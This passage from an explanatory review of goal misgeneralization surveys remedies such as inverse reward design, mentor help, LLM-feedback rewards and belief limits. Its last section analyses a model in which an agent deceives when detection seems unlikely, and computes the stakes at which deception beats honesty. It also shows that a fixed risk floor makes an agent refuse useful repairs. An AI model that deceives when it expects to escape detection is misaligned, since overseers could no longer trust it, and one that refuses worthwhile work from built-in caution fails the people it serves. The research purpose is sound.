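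They tested this on small maps. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. The cautious robot avoided the lava much better than one that took the written reward literally. In a harder version, the designer had forgotten that lava might exist, and the robot saw only 50 numbers describing each square. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the reward was built directly on those numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to explain behavior planned on the classifier's labels with a reward built on the raw numbers.

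Another of their tests is closer to the coin game. Two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain in training, but in the test, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot went to a square that both sensors identified as the target. Caution worked because one option was good under both hypotheses. There is no such option in a coin level where the agent has time to reach only the coin or the wall, since either choice may earn nothing.

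Caution also leaves the robot's beliefs untested, as it does the diner's, even though it makes an untested belief less likely to lead to harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if it had never seen gold before. They expect that asking the designer further questions will be key to using this kind of uncertainty well.

Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that comes up with its own rival goals. Their algorithm is proprietary, but they compare it to methods such as *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which trains one network to give several answers to each question. The answers must all be right on the training data, and training penalizes the network when they agree too closely on new, unlabeled data. A few labels then show which set of answers to trust. The new data must include cases where the misleading cue gives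 the wrong answer. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures how often the cue is right in this data with a "spurious ratio", which runs from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

For the coin agent, that data came from images of levels with moved coins, so the developer still had to supply the missing situations, though not the rewards in them. The agent did best after a human picked the right goal, but by then it had also practiced in the new levels for 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of the reward. The ordinary agent had no such practice, which may explain some of the difference. In the level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall, the new agent turned back for the coin, which is better evidence that its goal had changed.

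Later work on inverse reward design has looked for easier ways to collect evidence and other ways to make the robot cautious. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the algorithm treats each one as evidence of what she wants. This took designers less work than writing one reward for all the environments and gave better results. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a robot that prefers actions whose reward varies little across its hypotheses about what the designer wants.

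Keeping several possible goals under consideration can limit the damage from both kinds of untested belief, because the approach doesn't depend on why the evidence is missing. It works only if the right goal is among those considered, and if the agent can either choose an option acceptable under all of them or ask someone which is right.

### Asking someone who knows

The Bayesian learner that gives the wall a probability of 0.8 has good reason to ask, since an answer is worth up to 2 points to it in a level where it has time to reach the coin or the wall but not both. An answer would be worth nothing to a learner that was certain of the wall.

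In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a real coin agent asks for help at the right time. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right, and another, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. Whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose the agent's next move. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, all based on the probabilities the agent gave to its possible moves, and varied the threshold to see how much help the agent needed.

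Help always improved the agent's score, even when the agent rarely asked for it. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the far wall, and hardly ever when it passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have noticed that the expected reward had not come. A simpler possibility is that the agent had never spent time at the wall in training, because every run ended when it got the coin. Both explanations fit the equilibrium model, in which a learner has no reason to doubt a confirmed belief until one of the belief's predictions fails.

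The researchers next used a program that detects unusual images, so that the agent could ask as soon as it saw a coin in the wrong place. This worked better, especially when the program examined the agent's internal representation of the image. Yet asking at random moments did about as well, and clearly better than the five uncertainty measures, probably because random requests often came before the agent had passed the coin.

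To find out how much the timing of help requests could improve, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to request help. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone. The program that received the game's images requested help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the agent's internal representation requested help 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it. It seemed to do so near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin at all.

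This makes it hard to describe the agent as a Bayesian with two hypotheses. A learner that assigns even a small probability to "the coin gives the reward" should detect when the coin is somewhere new. This agent seems to have had no such hypothesis, so no rule based on its own uncertainty could have determined when it should ask.

Asking for help also gets around the false belief without correcting it. The expert chose the moves and the agent learned nothing from them, so it would have failed again without the expert. Help is still useful when training can't test the belief, provided something prompts the agent to ask in time. But if the agent could test the belief and chooses not to, asking only in unfamiliar situations would probably do nothing. The learner in the tunnel game, for example, sees the same layout on every run and has no reason to ask. Asking at random times would be more useful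 there, because the expert would sometimes lead the learner down the tunnel, and a single rewarded trip would correct the belief if the learner were still learning.

The case for a mentor is stronger when mistakes are permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that most online learning algorithms try everything, which makes sense only if every mistake can be repaired. Help from a supervisor can replace some of that trial and error. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) offer test environments for a harder version of the problem, in which the agent must learn when to hand over control without interacting with the expert during training.

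### Borrowing a language model's judgment

A language model can sometimes detect what a developer has missed. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to correct a mouse that had learned to go to the upper right of a maze instead of to the cheese. In training, the cheese was always in a region around that corner, and they repeated the experiment with regions of different sizes.

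The researchers paused training two thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 samples from 300 of the mouse's runs, asking how its goal might fail elsewhere. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4's answer included the possibility that the mouse had learned the cheese's location. The researchers then let the mouse run in mazes with the cheese anywhere, recorded 158 runs, and formed 1,800 pairs from them. GPT-4 chose the better run in each pair. They showed it every pair in both orders because it tended to favor the second run. A reward model trained on these preferences then replaced the game's reward for the last third of training, which took place in the original mazes.

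The mouse found the cheese more often than an ordinarily trained one for seven of the region sizes and did about equally well for three others. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. This fits the equilibrium model well. In the size 1 mazes, going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same behavior, so even a perfect judge has nothing to correct. With larger regions, the mouse sometimes went to the corner when the cheese was nearby, and the new reward model could penalize that more heavily than the game did.

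The method therefore strengthens evidence that training already contains. It does not help with a belief that is untestable in training unless the final training also uses new mazes. Nait El Barj and Sautory mention that option, but they wanted a method for developers who cannot change the training environment or have no reward for the new one. For a belief that is untested by choice, a judge could help by rating the untried action highly, but only if the learner tries it or the judge's reward model generalizes to it from other behavior.

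GPT-4 was a useful judge even though it was poor at the task itself. It judged correctly whether a path reached the cheese in 77 of 100 cases, in half of which the path did reach it, but it could solve only 10 percent of the mazes, and none that needed more than three moves. A 23 percent error rate would be less reassuring if mistakes had serious consequences. It is also unclear how far such results apply to language model agents doing long tasks. The evidence for process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning, comes mostly from mathematics. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how language model agents fail, concludes that this evidence does not show that process reward models can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long series of actions.

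### Ruling out dangerous beliefs

Xu and colleagues propose limiting what an agent can believe, an approach they call "Subjective Model Engineering". They prove that the agent in their model of deception is safe in the long run exactly when it cannot believe that the detection rate is 45 percent or less, the range in which deception looks at least as good as honesty.

Xu and colleagues suggest three ways to build such an agent. Developers could add a separate component that estimates risks and can't report one below a fixed minimum. They could also add many examples of failure and caution to the pretraining data. Or researchers could find the part of the network that represents the chance of detection and prevent it from taking low values. Xu and colleagues tested none of these, since their experiments relied on prompts.

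This remedy chooses an equilibrium in advance and makes it permanent, whereas the other remedies expose a false belief. That is harmless, and even desirable, when the unwanted act is deception and the true detection rate is low, because the developer wants honesty anyway. It does harm when the same minimum applies to something useful. Suppose a risky repair has the same payoffs as deception, with 100 points for success and −100 for failure, and in fact fails only 5 percent of the time. The repair is worth 90 points on average, compared with 10 for leaving things alone. An agent that cannot believe in a failure rate below 90 percent values the repair at −80 and never attempts it, so it gives up an average of 80 points every time. Even if it were made to carry out 100 repairs and 95 of them worked, it would still expect the next one to fail, whereas the diner could have changed their mind after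 two good meals.

The protection also depends on the stakes. If a successful deception paid 2,000 points instead of 100, an agent that expected detection 90 percent of the time would value deception at

$$0.1 \times 2{,}000 - 0.9 \times 100 = 110$$

points and prefer it to honesty. A developer would have to set the minimum for the largest temptation the agent will ever face, and a higher minimum makes it refuse more useful actions.

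In principle, belief design works on both kinds of untested belief because it needs no evidence. A coin agent that could not represent the belief that reaching the wall earns reward would have to learn something else, even if the levels never separated the wall from the coin. But the developer must know which belief to exclude, and a developer who already suspects that the agent will mistake the wall for its goal can move the coin away from the wall instead.
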